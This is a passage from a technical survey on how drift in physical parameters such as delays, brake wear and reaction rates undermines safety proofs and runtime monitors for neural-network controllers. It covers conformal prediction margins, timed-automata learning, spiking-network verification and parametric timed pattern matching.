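| Delay d | 0 s | 0.3 s |
| Time constant τ | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Lag behind a steadily rising command | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Share of a sudden change completed after 0.2 s | 33% | 0% |
| Share completed after 1 s | 86% | 97% |
| Time to complete 90% | 1.15 s | 0.76 s |

Motor B meets a requirement to complete 90 percent of a change within one second, but motor A does not. Engineers cannot tell from recordings of steady rises which motor is running. They can send test signals such as sudden steps, but these may be disruptive or dangerous on a train with passengers or in a chemical plant.

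### A delay without a weight of its own

Suppose a very simple network predicts a motor's speed from the last five commands, with a control period of 100 milliseconds:

speed = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + w₄u₄ + w₅u₅

Here uᵢ is the command from i periods ago. For a delay of 200 milliseconds, w₂ is 1 and the other weights are 0. For 300 milliseconds, w₃ is 1 instead. For 250 milliseconds, the network might set both w₂ and w₃ to 0.5, so no single weight equals the delay.

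Another network might have w₁ and w₄ equal to 0.5 instead. If the commands rise steadily, both networks make the same predictions, because the commands they use are on average 2.5 periods old. But after a sudden command, the first network predicts a complete response after 300 milliseconds and the second after 400. A check against a limit of 350 milliseconds would pass the first network and fail the second, although both fit the training data perfectly.

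Larger networks can represent the same behaviour in even more ways. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the output, so a layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Two training runs can therefore produce very different weights for the same behaviour, and a method for reading the delay from one network may not work on the other.

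Linear networks with memory are an exception. An engineer can calculate their time constants from the memory weights as a whole, and swapping neurons does not affect the result. In a nonlinear network, the same calculation generally gives different answers at different speeds and loads.

### A reaction that slowed by 3 percent

Bonassi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards lifelong learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for control design*, studied how drift affects such a model using a simulated chemical reactor in which substance A turns into B, and B into C. They trained a recurrent network with 10 neurons and 724 weights on 100 recordings of the reactor. The rate constant k_A of the first reaction was 0.336 per second during training, then fell to 0.326 over 100 seconds.

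This 3 percent change raised the network's mean squared prediction error about 22-fold, from 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ to 31.84 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper's text gives 31.48 × 10⁻⁵, but the four errors in its table average 31.85 × 10⁻⁵.) Because this measure squares each error, the typical error grew about 4.7-fold.

Almost all of the increase came from the concentrations of A and B. The predictions of the liquid level and temperature hardly changed, so an engineer might suspect the reaction rather than a valve. But the speed of the reaction depends on two constants and the temperature T:

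k_A · exp(−E/T)

In the simulated reactor, E is −100. At 313 kelvin, changing E to about −90.5 would slow the reaction by the same 3 percent as the drop in k_A. Even at 333 kelvin, the two explanations would give reaction speeds only 0.2 percent apart. The prediction error alone therefore doesn't establish which constant has changed.

Bonassi and colleagues repeatedly adjusted all 724 weights rather than estimating k_A. They chose each adjustment to reduce the error over a short recent period, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. The best version used ten time steps, covering one second and about 40 measured values. Many different adjustments can fit so few values equally well, and the penalty favours the smallest.

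The adjustment reduced the error by 77 percent to 7.24, which is still five times the original value. It also more than doubled the error for the liquid level, which the drift had not affected. The reported computing time was 24.8 seconds. If each adjustment took that long, the method was much too slow to keep up with the reactor.

The proof that the weights converge to the right values assumes that exactly one set of weights matches the reactor, that the reactor does not change, and that the network's internal state is known. A known state would show which neuron is which, but for this type of network the state has to be estimated, so versions of the same network with the neurons rearranged remain possible. The tests suggest that the method still improves predictions when these assumptions fail. However, the new weights do not show whether k_A is still above a safe minimum, and a proof about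 the old network does not cover the new one.

### Do latent codes match physical quantities?

Many newer robot policies take a latent code as an extra input, so they can adapt without changing their weights. Researchers can test what a code contains with a linear probe. They collect codes from runs with known mass or friction, and fit a weighted sum of the code's entries to predict the known value. If the sum also predicts the value on new runs, the code contains this information in a simple form.

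A simpler check is to plot the codes, as in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), where a robot arm handles objects whose properties it cannot see. The policy and a second network use the same code, which helps the second network predict the result of each action. After an attempt, the system adjusts the code to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual results. Closed doors that look the same but open in four ways (push or pull, left or right) all start with the same code. After several attempts, the codes form four separate groups that match the four kinds of door.

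Adapting the code also helped on a real robot, where it reduced the average number of attempts needed to lift an uneven bar from 3.0–3.6 to 1.8–2.7, depending on the bar's centre of mass.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the code does not reliably measure the hidden properties. The researchers divided each property's range into five segments and trained the system only on the first, third and fifth. The table gives the average number of attempts before success in simulation.

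| Task | Hidden property | Trained segments | Segments left out | No adaptation, trained on full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a bar | Centre of mass | 2.25 | 4.56 | 4.96 |
| Push a bar | Centre of mass | 4.48 | 6.34 | 7.95 |
| Slide a brick | Friction | 3.14 | 3.36 | 6.39 |

The gaps between training values hardly mattered for friction. But in the lifting task, the robot needed twice as many attempts for values in the gaps, almost as many as without adaptation. This is a concern for drift because a parameter that changes gradually passes through the values in the gaps.

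Developers can also train a network to retain physical information. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for legged robots that walk without cameras. During training, they used an additional output to reconstruct facts about the robot and the terrain that were available only in the simulator. The finished controller does not use this output, but linear probes could still recover the information from every layer before the motor commands, partly because the same variables were training targets. The researchers point out that a robot can walk successfully by exploiting coincidences in its training data, so success alone does not show what information it has retained.

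In *Bilinear gating of motor primitives* (2026), a network for a simulated four-legged robot received a separate label for each of four friction levels, and the labels did not indicate the levels' order. The levels nevertheless lay along a smooth curve in the network's internal values. This shows that training can produce a physically meaningful order, but not that the network can infer friction from its own movements.

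A probe's success does not show that the policy uses the information or that the probe will stay accurate after drift. Suppose heavy loads always came with high friction in the training data. A probe could then predict load from an internal representation that encodes only friction. If wear later raised the friction of an unloaded robot, the probe would predict a load that isn't there. A proof also needs a bound on the parameter, so the probe's error would have to be bounded too.

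Some networks output physical quantities directly, which makes them easier to check. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists methods that estimate payload mass, friction or joint limits, and presents its own method for estimating the force on a robot in three directions. The system in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) identifies changes to a robot's body, such as a 5 kg load or a restricted joint, within half a second. An engineer can compare an estimated mass with the load's true mass. But if the robot has to react within one second, identifying the change can take up to half of that time.

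These studies mostly concern masses, forces, friction and terrain, not delays or time constants. A delay is probably harder to infer. An object's mass affects the result of a single push, but a delay only becomes apparent when the system compares commands with movements over several control periods.

### When the weights themselves may vary

An engineer could try to do without the physical parameter. If the drift in the reactor corresponds to a change in the learned model's weights, a proof that allows every weight some tolerance might cover that drift. A controller's weights can also vary without retraining. For example, analog chips represent weights as physical quantities that differ slightly from one device to the next.

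Allowing weights to vary changes the mathematics of verification. A connection with a fixed weight of 3 turns the input x into 3x, which is linear. If the weight w can have any value from 2.9 to 3.1, the result is wx, a product of two unknowns, and constraints containing such products are called bilinear. The next layer multiplies this result by another unknown weight.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) examines how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether any weights within the tolerances, together with any permitted input, can produce an output in a given region. For networks whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged, this is easy if the weights are fixed, but Wurm proves that it is ∃ℝ-complete if they can vary. It is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution,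 a problem for which no efficient algorithm is known.

The proof builds networks that contain polynomial equations. Two connections share one stored weight q. The first multiplies a neuron's value v by q, and the second passes q itself to the output. If the output region requires qv to be 1 and q to equal the value of another neuron, the product of the two neurons' values must be 1. Combined with equations for sums, this makes the problem as hard as solving any system of polynomial equations.

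The hardness result holds even if

- each stored weight has its own independent interval,
- no weight serves more than two connections,
- the intervals shrink as the network grows, in proportion to any fixed power of 1 divided by the number of weights,
- the output region consists only of linear equations.

The same is true of ReLU networks. Wurm also proves a matching result for the safety question of whether every permitted combination of weights and inputs keeps such a network's output on the safe side of a single linear limit.

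The theorem does not settle the case where each weight has an independent interval and serves only one connection. Wurm presents analog chips as the practical case, but a fully connected network on such a chip can be of this unsettled kind. Networks that apply the same weights across a whole image are closer to those the theorem covers. The case of a single inexact weight is also open, as is the hardness of the safety question for networks without ReLU neurons.

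The result concerns the weights of feedforward networks, which have no memory, so it does not directly cover the reactor's recurrent network. It also does not concern the braking rate, mass or other parameters of the plant, so a proof with a symbol for the braking rate, like the one for the train, is no harder. Interval methods may still succeed on a particular network with variable weights, but they can also be inconclusive. The result is from a preprint dated 25 September 2026. Wurm says he used a language model to draft some of the arguments and checked every proof himself.

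Weight tolerances would not be a good substitute for k_A even with a fast verifier. If all 724 weights can vary independently, most combinations will not correspond to any reactor, and those combinations may make the proof fail.

### Learning timed automata from behaviour

Developers can instead choose a model that contains explicit time limits. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents a program that learns timed automata for a system whose internal structure it cannot observe. The program tests whether the system can carry out particular actions after particular delays, builds a separate automaton for each component, and checks whether the automata together match the system. Each automaton has one clock, which restarts after every action.

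The program finished on 213 of 240 randomly generated systems and on all six case studies. A tool such as UPPAAL can work with models of this kind, and an engineer can compare a learned limit such as "between 2 and 3 seconds" directly with the requirement.

The learned limits are whole numbers, so the program does not distinguish a delay of 2.1 units from one of 2.9. A smaller unit would make drift between those values visible but would also create more cases to learn. The method also assumes a check that can determine with certainty whether the learned model matches the system. For a real machine, developers would have to approximate this check with tests, which may miss a difference.

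Some timing parameters also cannot be identified from the behaviour of the whole system. Suppose two components must start an action together, and their clocks always restart together. One can start up to 5 seconds after its last action and the other up to 3 seconds. The system then never starts later than 3 seconds, so no test of the whole system can reveal the limit of 5. The learned model is correct for now, but if the second component slows down and its limit rises to 6 seconds, the system's limit becomes the hidden 5 seconds.

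Real delays also vary at random. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, learn the distribution of each step's delay in a system by repeating the step many times. According to a standard inequality they cite, 738 repetitions are enough to estimate the whole distribution to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 1 point. The delays may drift while the program collects this many samples.

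Dengler and colleagues also deal with states that give the same responses with different delays. For example, a brake might report "braking" and then "stopped" whether it is hot or cold, but take longer when hot. A program that compares only the reports would merge the two states and mix their stopping times.

A readable automaton does not always include timing. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) learns state machines from numerical recordings of a network security system and an autopilot. It divides the numbers into ranges automatically, which produced machines that were on average 49 percent smaller and 42 percent more accurate than those learned with ranges chosen by experts. But the machines have no clocks, so they describe the order of events without time limits.

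### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, neurons exchange short pulses, and each neuron has a number called its potential. At every time step, the neuron multiplies its potential by a leak factor r and adds the weighted pulses it receives. If the result reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and its potential returns to zero.

The threshold and leak factor r directly determine when the neuron fires. A neuron with a threshold of 100 that receives an input of 20 at every step fires at the seventh step if r = 0.9 and at the ninth if r = 0.85. If r = 0.8, it never fires, because its potential approaches 100 but does not reach it.

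*A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) presents a tool for verifying networks in which firing is partly random. The tool translates a network for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event by examining all the states a model can reach. The number of states grows very quickly, from 18 for a single neuron with rest periods after firing to 362,289 for a chain of four such neurons. Verification ran out of memory on a network of five neurons.

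The tool reduces the number of states by rounding the weights, which range from −100 to 100, to whole numbers from −3 to 3. For a chain of four neurons without rest periods, this cuts the number from 6,917 to 88. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that rounding lets them verify chains of up to eight neurons instead of four if the model includes rest periods, and more than ten instead of five or six if it does not.

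Rounding can also change when a neuron fires. For a neuron with one input and a threshold of 100, the rounded version is certain to match the original in a single step only if the weighted sum is more than about 17 below the threshold or at least 50 above it. In the example with an input of 20, the input becomes 1 and the threshold becomes 3. The tool rounds the potential down after each leak, so the potential stays at 1 and the neuron never fires, even with r = 0.9. The rounded model would miss both the original firing time and the effect of the drift.

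A symbolic proof avoids the rounding. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025) uses Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove properties of six basic types of small circuit. A single proof of this kind can cover inputs of any length and arbitrary parameter values, including every leak factor in a range. However, people have to find the proofs, and these circuits are far smaller than a network that controls a robot from camera images.

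### A dosing network with a mechanistic model

A controller can remain an ordinary neural network if the timing parameters are in a separate model of the process it controls. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. A network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

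The effect of a dose D on the concentration after t hours follows the equation

C(t) = D kₐ / (V (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ, and the drug spreads through a volume V. The concentration from a single dose peaks after ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) hours.

The safety rule requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to stay within the limit. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time a dose takes to peak, earlier doses contribute less and less while the new one takes effect. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq for any number of doses, with symbolic rates.

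The peak is proportional to the dose, so the rule is linear in the network's output and an existing neural network verifier can check it. As with the car controllers, this check needs numerical parameter values, so a patient with different rates needs a new check.

The explicit rates also make it possible to calculate the effect of drift. Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and the limit is 20 units. For a patient with no drug in the blood, the largest dose the rule allows peaks at exactly 20 units after about 2.6 hours. If the patient's kidneys weaken and kₑ falls to 0.05, the same dose peaks at about 22. If kₐ is also only 0.1, the peak comes after almost 14 hours, but the next dose is due after 12, so the proof's assumption about the interval no longer holds. The drug itself could cause the fall in kₑ, since it can damage the kidneys.

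The equation is simple enough to make the proof possible, but this simplicity limits the equation's accuracy. It treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, while more accurate models of vancomycin use several. The network's training data came from 50 simulated patients, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats an infection. The safety rule prevents only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would also pass. Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the guarantee.

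## How can a monitor tell that a timed requirement is at risk?

A monitor can check a timed requirement without a value for the braking factor or any other hidden parameter. For example, to check that a vehicle slows to below 1 m/s within 2 s of coming within 10 m of an obstacle, the monitor needs only measurements of distance and speed. But whether the vehicle meets this requirement depends on its speed after it comes within 10 m.

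### What the signal has already decided

The vehicle with weak brakes that broke this rule was within 10 m of the obstacle at 2 s, so it had until 4 s to slow down. Its speed was 2.4 m/s at 2 s, 1.8 m/s at 3 s and 1.3 m/s at 4 s. At 3 s the outcome still looks open, because the robustness value for this window could end up anywhere between −0.8 and 1. The lower bound is −0.8 because the lowest speed so far is 0.8 m/s above the 1 m/s limit, and the upper bound is 1 because the speed cannot fall below zero.

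A known limit on the braking narrows this range. If the vehicle can slow by at most 0.8 m/s each second, its speed at 4 s will be at least 1.0 m/s. The monitor can therefore report at 3 s that a violation is certain, one second before the deadline but too late to prevent it. Full braking from 2 s would have brought the speed down to 0.8 m/s by 4 s, but at 2 s the measurements alone did not show that it was necessary.

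The temporal operator determines which verdict a monitor can reach early. Without a known limit on the system's motion, the monitor can confirm "eventually within 2 s" as soon as the condition holds, but can reject it only at the deadline. It can reject "always for 2 s" as soon as the condition fails, but needs the full two seconds to confirm it.

When a formula depends on future events, Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool calculates how far ahead the formula reaches, waits that long, and then evaluates it using operators that refer to the past. For example, "if there is a request, a grant follows within 5 time units" becomes "if there was a request 5 units ago, there has been a grant since". Nested time limits add up, so for the signal that must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for 300, the verdict comes 900 units after the trigger.

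The conversion delays every part of a formula equally. If an engineer adds "the distance is at least 5 m" to the formula for the speed rule, the tool reports a distance below 5 m two seconds late, although a single measurement is enough to detect it. Using a separate monitor for each requirement avoids this delay.

A late verdict can still start a fallback, but to prevent the violation itself, the monitor has to forecast the rest of the signal.

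### Putting a margin on the forecast

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that uses a neural network to predict the system's future states from those observed so far. The monitor calculates the robustness value of the whole trajectory, observed and predicted. Because the network can be wrong, the monitor subtracts a margin from this value and raises an alarm if the result is not positive.

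Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the margin from past errors. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded runs that played no part in training the network. For each one, the engineer

1. cuts the recording off at the moment when the monitor would make its forecast,
2. has the network predict the rest,
3. subtracts the true robustness value from the predicted one.

A large positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. With a failure allowance of 5 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

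If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5 percent. This holds however inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network produces large errors and therefore a large margin.

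If the margin is 0.3 and the forecast gives a robustness value of 0.5, the true value is at least 0.2 with 95 percent probability. A forecast value of 0.2 triggers an alarm even though the predicted trajectory satisfies the requirement, because the lower bound is then −0.1. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies a similar check to a learned controller. It calculates the lowest robustness value of any trajectory within a set distance of the forecast, and a negative result triggers a safety override.

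The 5 percent refers to all runs, which makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs violate the requirement. The guarantee allows about 50 runs in which the error exceeds the margin, and all 50 could be among the 60 violations. If a system fails in fewer than 5 percent of runs, the monitor could miss every failure and still meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only one forecast per run. With ten forecasts, the chance that at least one error exceeds its margin can be as high as 50 percent. To cover the whole run, the engineer can take the largest of the ten errors from each recorded run and rank those 99 numbers instead. Whether a guarantee covers one forecast or the whole run matters when comparing published results. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), for example, gives separate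 results for calibration at random times and over whole episodes.

### What drift does to the margin

The counting argument assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. If all 99 calibration runs used new brakes and the new run uses worn ones, its error will probably be among the largest.

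For the vehicle with weak brakes, a network trained on good brakes might predict at 2 s that the speed at 4 s will be 0.9 m/s, which gives a robustness value of 0.1. If the network's errors with good brakes were small, the margin might be 0.05. The predicted robustness exceeds this margin, so the monitor raises no alarm. But the true speed at 4 s is 1.3 m/s, so the true robustness is −0.3 and the vehicle violates the requirement. The predicted robustness is wrong by 0.4, eight times the margin.

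Zhao and colleagues allow for drift by assuming a limit on how much the distribution of runs can change. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If this distance is at most 0.03 and an error above the margin has a probability of 2 percent during calibration, its probability in operation is at most 5 percent. The engineer therefore calibrates with an allowance of 2 percent, and the margin becomes the 98th smallest of the 99 errors.

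| Total variation distance, at most | Allowance for calibration | Margin with 99 errors | Fewest runs for a finite margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95th smallest | 19 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 96th smallest | 24 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 98th smallest | 49 |
| 0.04 | 1% | largest | 99 |
| 0.045 | 0.5% | none | 199 |
| 0.05 | 0% | none | no number is enough |

In the last row, the change may use up the entire allowance. Five percent of the runs in operation could then have errors larger than any in the calibration data, and no finite margin is certain to cover them. More calibration runs don't help, because they come from the old conditions.

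### Tests in simulation

In Zhao and colleagues' first example, an F-16 aircraft must stay at a height of at least 60 feet for 105 time steps. They took one simulated flight and added random noise to the height, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for operation. They estimated a total variation distance of 0.142 between the forecast errors in the two conditions. Subtracting this from the 20 percent failure allowance leaves 5.8 percent for calibration. With 2,000 calibration runs, this correction raises the margin from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. In 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, only the corrected margin achieved the intended 80 percent success rate.

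The formal guarantee assumes a limit on the change in whole trajectories, but a limit on the change in forecast errors is sufficient and much easier to meet. In the F-16 example, the noise at each time step is independent, so small differences add up over the flight. The total variation distance for the full series of 106 heights is about 0.74, far above the allowance of 0.2, so a limit on whole trajectories would have allowed no finite margin.

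Their second example is a simulated robot arm that shows a box to a human inspector before putting it down. The box must stay below a speed limit near the inspector. To create a distribution shift, the researchers moved the range of starting positions by 1 cm along each of two axes and estimated a distance of 0.051 between the forecast errors. They excluded runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box, so the test does not show whether the monitor would have predicted those failures.

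*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of machines. The drift in its main test is closer to the kind that affects timing. Five simulated drones fly between 14 obstacles, and one of them has to cover about 600 units by time step 120 without a collision. At step 50, the monitor forecasts the remaining 70 steps. The reference speed drops from 6 in the calibration runs to 5.9 in the test runs.

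This slowdown of less than 2 percent produced an estimated distance of 0.172, out of an allowance of 0.2. The margin rose from the 401st smallest of 500 errors to the 487th. With this larger margin, the success rates over 50 repetitions were centred above the intended 80 percent. A somewhat larger slowdown would presumably have used up the allowance and left no finite margin. The method therefore seems better suited to small differences between a simulator and a real machine than to years of wear.

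A single robustness value does not show which part of a requirement is at risk. Zhao and colleagues therefore offer two further versions that calculate a margin for every condition at every future time step, such as the drone's height at step 90. One version draws a region around each predicted position and searches it for the worst point. The other ranks the errors in the conditions directly. Both are more cautious than necessary. In one comparison with an allowance of 30 percent, their lower bounds held in all 100 test runs.

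The region search is also slow. On a longer requirement that includes radio contact with an observer on the ground, the search took 3.1 seconds per run for five drones, compared with 0.09 seconds for ranking the conditions and 0.05 for the basic method. For ten drones, it took 7.8 seconds. These figures exclude the time for the forecast. A monitor that needs 3.1 seconds would be too slow for a requirement with a two-second deadline.

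A monitor's usefulness also depends on how well its network forecasts. In the same comparison, the basic method's lower bound held in 78, 69 and 87 of 100 runs with three different networks, against a target of 70. The shortfall of one run is well within chance. The network that scored 87 made the worst forecasts. Its errors were so large that the lower bounds gave little information about individual runs, so a monitor using it would raise many false alarms in practice.

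### How would anyone know the size of the shift?

To check the theory, the researchers in both studies estimated the size of the shift from runs under the changed conditions (500 runs in the drone test). They acknowledge that this size is often unknown in practice. An engineer then has to choose it as a tuning parameter, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

An engineer with 500 runs under the new conditions hardly needs the correction, because the ordinary method could use those runs as its calibration data and would then need no assumption about the shift. With an allowance of 20 percent, the ordinary method needs only four runs to give a finite margin, although a margin based on so few runs would be very unreliable.

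Small shifts are also hard to measure. To tell a distance of 0.03 from one of 0.05, a monitor should estimate it to within about 0.01. According to the inequality that Dengler and colleagues cite for delays, that takes 18,445 measurements. A vehicle that stops 50 times a day would need about a year to collect them, and its brakes would keep wearing during that time.

The correction could be more useful for filling gaps between tested conditions. An engineer could record runs with new, half-worn and fully worn brakes, calculate a margin for each, and use the largest. That margin covers the three tested conditions without any correction, so the correction would only have to cover the difference between a brake in service and the nearest tested one. The drone result suggests that even these gaps may be too large, in which case the engineer would need to test more than three levels of wear.

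### Giving relevant runs more weight

If the new conditions already occur in the calibration data but have become more common, the engineer can reweight the calibration runs. Suppose 80 of 100 runs used light loads and 20 used heavy ones, but in operation the proportions are now reversed. Each light run then gets a weight of 0.25 and each heavy run a weight of 4, so that heavy runs make up 80 percent of the total weight. The margin is the value below which 95 percent of the total weight lies.

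This reduces accuracy because 20 runs now carry most of the weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100² / 325, or about 31, so the 100 weighted runs give about as much accuracy as 31 equally weighted ones.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies such weights to a program that learns STL formulas from examples. The program sorts completed trajectories into two classes, such as normal and anomalous, so unlike the forecasting monitors it does not give advance warning. The correct weight for each calibration run is the probability density of its trajectory in operation divided by the density during training. These densities are unknown, so the researchers estimate the ratio from how close the trajectory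 is to its neighbours in the operational data and in the training data. They also limit very large and very small weights. The guarantee holds for the correct weights, but the researchers do not prove that it holds for the approximate ones.

The researchers tested the method on naval surveillance data and on a simulated robot that puts a block into a basket. Weighted and ordinary calibration gave almost the same results. The researchers suggest this is because they had already adjusted the learned formulas to data from the new conditions, which probably left little for the weights to correct. The experiments therefore support adjusting the formulas more than weighting the calibration.

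For the basket task, the program learned the rule that the block must be inside a certain rectangle from time steps 17 to 19. A robot that has slowed down and delivers the block at step 20 would break this rule, even if the block lands in the right place. Whether that should count as a failure depends on whether the deadline was part of the task or a coincidence in the training data.

The main obstacle for a forecasting monitor is that its weights assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A change from light to heavy loads can meet this assumption if the load is among the measurements. Brake wear usually violates it, because a vehicle at the same distance and speed as before now takes longer to stop. The assumption is more plausible if the measurements include enough earlier braking to reveal the wear. Even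 then, the calibration data must contain some runs with similarly worn brakes, because weights can only adjust the influence of runs already in the data.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal methods, like the one in Kwon and colleagues' shield, don't need an estimate of the shift. A simple version with a 5 percent target raises the margin by 0.095 when a forecast's error exceeds it and lowers it by 0.005 otherwise. Nineteen reductions cancel one increase, so the margin stays level only if one error in twenty exceeds it.

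This leads to a guarantee that holds under any drift, because the calculation does not involve probabilities or exchangeability. If the margin stays between 0 and 1 over 1,000 forecasts, its increases and reductions must almost balance, so between 4 and 6 percent of the errors exceed it.

However, the guarantee covers only the long-run rate of misses. As with Kwon and colleagues' limit on unsafe steps, the misses could all occur close together, for example just after a brake starts to fail. Zhao and colleagues' robust method limits the probability of a miss for each new run, but only as long as the shift stays within the assumed limit.

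Adaptation is also slow to start, because the monitor can't calculate the error of a two-second forecast until two seconds later. At ten forecasts a second, a sudden change affects 20 forecasts before the first of their errors can raise the margin. In quiet periods, the margin keeps shrinking until some errors exceed it again, because the method adjusts it so that 5 percent of errors exceed it, rather than as few as possible. An engineer can prevent this by setting a minimum margin, which makes the monitor more cautious than the target requires.

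### Finding the time bound in a log

Parametric timed pattern matching expresses its results in seconds, whereas a maintenance engineer cannot tell from a total variation distance of 0.172 what has changed or how many seconds are left before a deadline. The method in *Offline timed pattern matching under uncertainty* (André, Hasuo and Waga, 2018) takes a log of timestamped events and a specification in which some time bounds are unknown. It finds every part of the log that fits the specification, along with all the values of the unknown bounds for which it fits.

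The specification is a timed automaton with parameters in place of some of its numbers. The method also turns the log into an automaton, with one clock that measures the time since the start. It lets the specification begin at any point in the log and runs the two automata together. The program IMITATOR then searches for all parameter values that allow the specification to reach its final location. Unlike the general problem for timed automata with parameters, this one always has a computable answer, because a log contains only finitely many events.

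The following made-up log records a vehicle's stops on a long descent, where the brakes gradually overheat. The specification is "after a brake command, braking starts within p seconds, and the speed then falls below 1 m/s within q seconds". The last two columns show the values of p and q for which each stop satisfies the specification.

| Brake command (s) | Braking starts (s) | Speed below 1 m/s (s) | Values of p | Values of q |
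|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 0.1 or more | 1.1 or more |
| 40.0 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 0.1 or more | 1.2 or more |
| 75.0 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 0.1 or more | 1.4 or more |
| 120.0 | 120.1 | 121.8 | 0.1 or more | 1.7 or more |

Suppose the vehicle must slow down within 2 seconds of the command. An ordinary monitor would return "satisfied" four times, but the parameter ranges show that the total response time has risen from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. The range for p has not changed, so the computer and the brake's control system react as quickly as before. The lower limit for q has risen by 0.6 seconds, which suggests that the extra time comes from the braking itself.

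Such a log could be misleading if the vehicle was travelling faster at the later stops, because it would then take longer to slow down even with perfect brakes. The engineer should compare stops from similar speeds and with similar loads, or include these conditions in the specification. A missing response is a separate problem. No value of q fits it, so a search that lists only successful matches would leave that stop out.

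The bound also depends on how many stops the log contains. The smallest bound that fits every stop is the longest response, and the longest of 1,000 responses will usually exceed the longest of ten even if nothing has drifted. A rising bound is evidence of drift only if it comes from parts of the log with the same number of stops.

André and colleagues designed the method for completed logs and tested it on examples from the car industry. It suits a daily or weekly maintenance check better than an alarm during a stop. The method does not forecast, but an engineer can extrapolate from its results. In the example, q rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds from one stop to the next. If the next increase is 0.4 seconds, the fifth stop will take 2.2 seconds and miss its deadline.

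## How can a monitor tell that a proof's assumptions have failed?

If a vehicle takes longer and longer to stop, its brakes have probably changed, but a safety proof made for the old brakes may still apply. To find out, a monitor has to test the proof's assumptions instead of the safety requirement. For a barrier certificate, it has to test the non-increase condition, which is the only condition that depends on how the machine moves.

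### Safe runs with a failed proof

A system can stay safe for a long time after its proof has stopped applying. Cao and colleagues simulated an oscillator with a valid certificate, then invalidated the certificate by adding a random force from step 100 onwards. At one point they checked, the expected value of the barrier function rose by 2.3 percent in a single step. Yet none of a million simulated runs left the safe region. A monitor that checked only for unsafe states would not have detected that the certificate no longer limited the risk.

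The first sign that a proof's assumptions have failed can also be a delay. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 units forwards or slips back by the same distance. On flat ground it slips in a quarter of its steps, so it gains 0.005 units per step on average. At that rate, it takes about 1,800 steps to come within 1 unit of the target, where it stops. The proof that it arrives assumes this average gain everywhere on the route.

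If a slope in the middle of the route makes the robot slip 35 percent of the time at its steepest point, the assumption is false there. The robot still arrives, but about 220 steps later. A monitor can't detect the problem from a single slip, because the robot also slips on flat ground.

### Why repeated tests raise too many false alarms

A monitor could count the slips and apply an ordinary statistical test. On flat ground, 100 steps contain 25 slips on average, and 33 or more in about 4.5 percent of cases. Raising an alarm at 33 or more slips therefore keeps the false-alarm rate of a single test below the usual 5 percent.

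But the journey consists of about 18 blocks of 100 steps. On flat ground, the chance that at least one block contains 33 or more slips and causes a false alarm is about 56 percent. Checking the most recent 100 steps after every step, rather than once per block, would cause even more false alarms.

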